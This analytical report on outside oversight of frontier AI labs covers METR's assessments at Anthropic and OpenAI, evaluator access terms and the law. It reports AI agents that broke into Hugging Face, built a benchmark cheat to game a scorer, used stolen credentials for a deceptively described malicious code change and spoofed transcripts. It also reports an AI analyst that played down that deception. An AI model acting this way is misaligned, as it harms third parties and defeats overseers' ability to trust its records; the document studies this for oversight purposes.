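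METR then tried to measure the acceleration. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models.

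For its main calculation, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR compared the index's growth rate since October 2025 with its rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | New growth rate ÷ old growth rate |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
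| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 means it now rises by 19. A ratio of 1.1 would mean it rises by 11, which leaves hardly any acceleration to explain. The choice of analysis therefore matters at least as much as the statistical noise in the main estimate.

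METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with their models less informative.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress rose by a factor of 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. The ends of the confidence interval give 1.4 and 2.4. So even someone who accepts all of METR's figures can't tell whether AI assistance had doubled the pace of progress by October, and the risk report covered July.

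### What Anthropic removed and why

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a warning that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

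METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast, which suggests that some did not. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about ambiguous evidence, as well as its ability to read clear measurements correctly.

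Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued against this kind of reliance in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that other scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on difficult questions. Cotra also argues that publishing the evidence would help labs copy one another's safety methods and make it easier to spot evaluators who are too friendly to the companies.

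Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a serious objection to publishing everything. If fast progress is dangerous, publishing methods that speed up research could add to the danger. Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards, which other labs ought to copy. It is weaker for the kind of information that Anthropic says it removed, although outsiders can't check whether all the redactions were of that kind.

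Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic on November 27 for the unredacted report. The company refused in a letter from Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. White called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

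Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day, December 4, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that a parliamentary committee could still see it in private. Anthropic's stated reason is less convincing as grounds for withholding a confidential copy, because competitors would learn something only if the copy leaked.

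### Six days at OpenAI

According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face on their own to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed about a month later. Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

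The team originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Because the first data had limitations, the company invited them back twice to see more data and run more experiments. They had seven agreed questions to answer and concentrated on July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. According to beSpacific (2026), a blog that reposted the opening of the report, this left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned remedies.

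Even within that week there was too much for three people to read. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 580 hours, roughly four times the working hours the team had on site, and the agents' own transcripts would take longer still. The researchers therefore had AI models do much of the reading, using tokens worth about $400,000 at API prices, which OpenAI paid for.

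The model the researchers used most, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have made it sound too concerning. The researchers had no specific evidence that either analyst had played down the deception on purpose. They caught this misleading summary, but they could not check every summary by hand.

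noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed, meaning they falsely recorded what an agent had done. Access to a lab's internal records is less useful when the systems under investigation can tamper with them.

The team concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them, not stealing the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, gives a strong reason to believe this. The agents had developed a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours, so they could already produce the answers and had little reason to steal them. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheat.

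The reason for the agents' behavior affects what OpenAI should fix. If they were trying to get the answers, better protection for the answer key would help. If they were trying to satisfy a scorer whose workings were unclear to them, they might behave the same way on other tests, including ones with no answer key to steal.

The scale was also new to outsiders. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Willison (2026), who had also read OpenAI's report, thought the number of agents was the biggest revelation in METR's report.

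The team could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. With access, the team could have repeated the task with one condition changed, for example by telling the agents that any route to the answer would count. If the agents had then not attacked Hugging Face, this would have been good evidence that worry about the scorer had driven the attack. Without such a test, the finding about motive depends on what the agents did and what they wrote about their reasons.

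OpenAI could redact the report too, but METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. Cotra says evaluators have to work around redactions because companies need to protect their intellectual property. Although the team did not publish its prompts or code, Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as the investigators could. Readers of the November assessment of Anthropic could not interpret its evidence that well.

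### Where inside evidence made a difference

| Subject | Public account | Inside evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's overall risk | Low | Low, as a best guess | Confirmed |
| Why misalignment risk was low | Capabilities, training and safeguards | Mainly limited capabilities | Changed |
| Anthropic's monitoring | Described in an appendix | Weaker than it appeared | Changed, by an unknown amount |
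| Speed-up from AI at Anthropic | Less than twofold | Close to twofold, possibly more | Changed |
| Motive of OpenAI's agents | To steal answers | Mainly to understand the scoring | Changed, but not tested on the main model |

METR confirmed Anthropic's overall ratings but changed much of the explanation behind them. This may be partly because the ratings are so broad. "Low" covers a wide range of probabilities, so new evidence can make a risk look several times higher without changing the rating. The detailed claims were easier to contradict, and they are more useful to a regulator deciding what a lab should do next.

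The confirmation about misalignment is also weaker than it looks, because the reviewers relied on Anthropic's own account of the evidence. Both companies chose to give METR access, which a lab with more to hide would be less likely to do. These cases may therefore underestimate how far public documents differ from internal evidence at other companies.

People with inside access could already answer some of the remaining questions. Anthropic and METR know which examples made the monitoring look weak, and they have seen the evidence behind the estimate of twofold acceleration. Publishing the examples and evidence, or showing them to a second evaluator, would let someone else judge whether METR interpreted them sensibly.

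More disclosure would not answer the other questions. METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence on acceleration, so an outsider who saw all of it might still not know whether the figure is 1.3 or 3. No one can run the experiment on the agents' motives unless OpenAI makes the main model available again.

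## Terms of third-party oversight at frontier labs

METR could correct parts of the labs' public accounts only because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access. How far anyone can rely on such a check depends on what the evaluators could see, which questions they could investigate, who chose and paid them, and what they could publish. Researchers without an agreement may break a product's terms of service by testing it.

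### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about one system. AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information than AAL-1 does, trust the company's statements less and look more broadly at risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

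In January 2026, AAL-1 matched the best existing practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet.

Auditing the whole company matters because labs use some unreleased models internally. An audit could correctly find that a released model is safe but miss a more capable one that staff use with poor monitoring.

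Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now assess frontier labs, contributed to the paper. They know the work well but would also benefit if audits became standard.

### Promises and pilots

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Anthropic named its first, Faculty, on September 18 in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to deploy them, and speak directly to employees. It acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

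On the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published an open letter setting conditions for this kind of work. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among the signatories. The table compares those conditions, as described in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), with the terms that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, later agreed with OpenAI for a pilot.

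| Condition in the letter | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| The same access as an internal assessor | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Access to the company's board | A board committee gets the full report and can hear complaints |
| Freedom to publish | Editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| Protection from retaliation | Not among the published terms |
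| Several evaluators with different specialities | OpenAI chose four organisations |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Its staff will still see material that outsiders normally can't, including the models' raw reasoning, a large number of transcripts from training and testing, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce also promises to report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined.

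OpenAI announced the full programme on November 16. The descriptions in the next table come mainly from its announcement, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring |
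| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

These subjects are worth studying, but none of the projects examines the company as a whole, as AAL-2 would. Critics also objected to the limits on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

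OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards existed for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Its caution about sharing Slack messages is understandable, since they would expose trade secrets unrelated to safety. But assessors who speak only to approved staff will mostly learn about problems that they or OpenAI already thought to look for. An employee with an unwelcome concern is unlikely to raise it if the company will hear about the conversation first.

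### Apollo's complaint

Apollo planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months. They would test four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion, meaning a model's attempts to get round its developer's controls.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also objected that Apollo was trying to influence the decision while talks were still going on, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

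Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may have meant to provide more later. But he doesn't say in the quoted reply what the initial access was, so outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate. In the November announcement, Apollo was promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage, along with training data, monitoring systems and contact with researchers. This doesn't settle the question either, because the wording implies more than one model but lets OpenAI choose which.

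If Meinke is right, the assessment can't test most of what it was meant to. Records from one part of a training run might show whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether the rest did. They also wouldn't show how models behaved when OpenAI's staff later used them. Nightingale similarly wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo accepted them anyway, but secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Without it, the public might have learned about the narrower scope only from the final report, or not at all.

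### Control over publication

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both labs had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

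The labs worry that embedded evaluators will learn valuable secrets and take them to a competitor. Negotiators have discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Such a bar would reduce leaks with fairly minor drawbacks if it applied to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, a group like METR, which has worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, would find it harder to compare the two labs.

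Security is another reason to give companies some control over publication. A report that explains how to get past a safeguard helps attackers until the company fixes the weakness. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Software companies often ask the same of security researchers. A delay with a fixed end gives the company time for repairs without letting it suppress the finding.

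Trade secrets are harder to deal with because readers may need the information a lab wants to protect in order to judge the risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training method makes a model hide its reasoning. The lab could reasonably want to keep the method secret, since it might help competitors build better models. But if the evaluator reports only that the model sometimes hides its reasoning, other labs can't tell whether their own methods pose the same risk.

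Both labs told Reuters that they wanted less control than the report implied. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. That right would apply to Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, if Faculty counts as a new firm. Anthropic's description doesn't fit METR's experience very well. METR had worked with the company before, yet Anthropic could veto its October review and later removed much of the evidence from the November assessment.

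OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports, only to remove secret details, and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts. Its agreements with Apollo and Transluce are more specific:

- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
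- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The rule about employees has a reasonable purpose, since staff can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But it gives the company a say over evidence from the people most likely to contradict it. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal partly addresses this problem, because a reader who learns that OpenAI declined to confirm ten statements will at least know to be cautious.

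The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious restriction. Transluce will study at least one such model, and if it finds a serious problem, it can report it only to OpenAI and its board committee. The committee will receive the unredacted findings, which helps if its members are willing to act on them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving full reports to regulators in some cases, so that someone outside the company can judge whether it responded properly.

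Evaluators can reduce the effect of any one lab's restrictions by assessing several labs together. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR gave each company a private report and published its overall findings after the companies approved what METR could disclose. Pooling results makes it easier to publish a worrying pattern without naming the company responsible, but readers then can't hold that company to account.

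### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic pays Faculty to evaluate it. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Even a conscientious evaluator has a reason to avoid offending a client that can choose someone else next year. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, which makes the relationship especially valuable. Accenture also earns money by helping companies use AI, so a report that frightened customers could hurt its main business.

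Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part, and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These are ordinary reasons for vetting visitors, but a company could use the same power to exclude a persistent critic. That would be harder if the company published how many people it rejected and the general reasons.

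According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work may still improve safety, but a project done mainly for OpenAI's own researchers gives the public less assurance than one whose main product is a public report.

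Evaluators can also have interests that don't come from the labs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a serious danger. A group with that background might judge ambiguous evidence more harshly than Accenture would. Having both kinds of evaluator at the same lab, as the open letter recommends, would show how much the conclusions depend on who does the evaluation.

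Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms. Such moves are common in this small field. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dean Ball, who both worked on Singer and colleagues' report about California's AI law, have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. An auditor who hopes to work for a lab may find it harder to criticise one, though these moves don't show that either person was biased.

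### Researchers nobody invited

Most outside researchers will never have an agreement with a lab, so they use ordinary accounts, whose terms commonly prohibit bypassing safeguards or collecting outputs automatically. A study of whether jailbreaks work has to try to bypass safeguards, and a large study usually has to automate collection. The company can close the researcher's account or sue, as it can over the fake accounts used in sock-puppet audits.

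Closing accounts can also distort the results. Suppose a team runs 1,000 prompts in order from mild to dangerous, and the company's automated systems close its account after 700. The 300 most dangerous prompts, which matter most, will go untested. If the team reports its results without mentioning the closure, the model will look safer than it is.

A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from being sued if they met certain conditions, such as avoiding other people's data and reporting dangerous flaws privately first. Researchers would also need a technical safe harbour, in which the company agrees not to close accounts used for such research. Neither would give researchers new access, but both would make it less risky to use the access they already have. This matters most to academics and journalists without a legal department.

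A company's promise binds only that company, so it couldn't stop a prosecutor from applying fraud law to a researcher's fake account, though a statute could. A safe harbour also has to exclude criminals who claim to be researchers. Companies could require researchers to register in advance, but they might then refuse their critics. Brundage and colleagues favour targeted protection for good-faith research that follows established practices, without leaving a gap in liability for harm. An independent body could decide who qualifies, so that neither the company nor the researcher has the final say.

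### What the law requires

| Rule | Status | What it requires or promises on outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Large developers must describe how they use third parties, but needn't hire any |
| EU AI Act | Law | Developers must test models that pose systemic risk; the European Commission can order its own evaluation |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Companies that sign promise independent external evaluations, with exceptions |
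| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies promise to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 |

As signed in 2025, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including their approach to using third parties to assess it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. A company that used none could comply by saying so. Developers may remove trade secrets from these documents but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk can lead to penalties, which gives companies a reason to be accurate even though the law doesn't require outsiders to check their work first. Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California's proposal to require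 independent testing would change the law's approach considerably.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on paper. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. They also commit not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, which is close to a safe harbour. But this protection seems to cover only evaluators to whom the company has given access, not everyone with an account. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but can show compliance in other ways.

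Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed on dates for their commitments in December. By December 31 they are to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

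The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract before the auditor had seen anything. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of keeping its commitments under the accord, which shows how broad the term "auditor" is. It could mean a team that examines one training run for a few weeks or one that inspects the whole company every year.

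Companies can also withdraw voluntary access. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. By December 1 the institute had published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so any refusal by OpenAI didn't last. But a government evaluator that depends on companies' goodwill can't plan its work confidently, and may hesitate to publish findings that could lose it access to the next model.

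### Many outsiders or a few insiders

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. And because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, records of their ordinary use are more valuable. Apollo wants to do this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But its point about timing is hard to dispute, since nobody can test a model they have never been given.

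Outside researchers have the advantage of numbers. Suppose 100 of them independently look for a flaw in a released chatbot, each with a 3% chance of finding it, and the lab's own team has a 60% chance. The chance that at least one outsider finds it is 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). But if the flaw is only in a model that the lab uses internally, the outsiders have no chance of finding it, while the inside team still has a 60% chance.

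The 95% figure also depends on the researchers trying different things. If they all ran the same benchmark, they would do little better than one researcher. Outsiders are most useful when they bring knowledge that a lab's chosen evaluators lack, as the Michigan hospital team did with its own patients' records. Outsiders also don't need the company's approval to publish.

The choice between outside and inside researchers should therefore depend on the question. Studies of bias, bad advice and misleading claims in released products need many outsiders. The experiments on access suggest that seeing a model's internals adds little to some of this work. Insiders are needed to study training, monitoring and unreleased models, but the current inside projects are too narrow to justify restricting outsiders in exchange. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public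 oversight.

Insiders can also help outsiders check models. After giving the company time to fix any dangerous weakness, a team that finds a problem in a released model could publish the prompts that trigger it, so that anyone with an account could check whether the fix worked. Transluce's terms don't allow it to do this for OpenAI's internal models, even though the public has no other way to check them.
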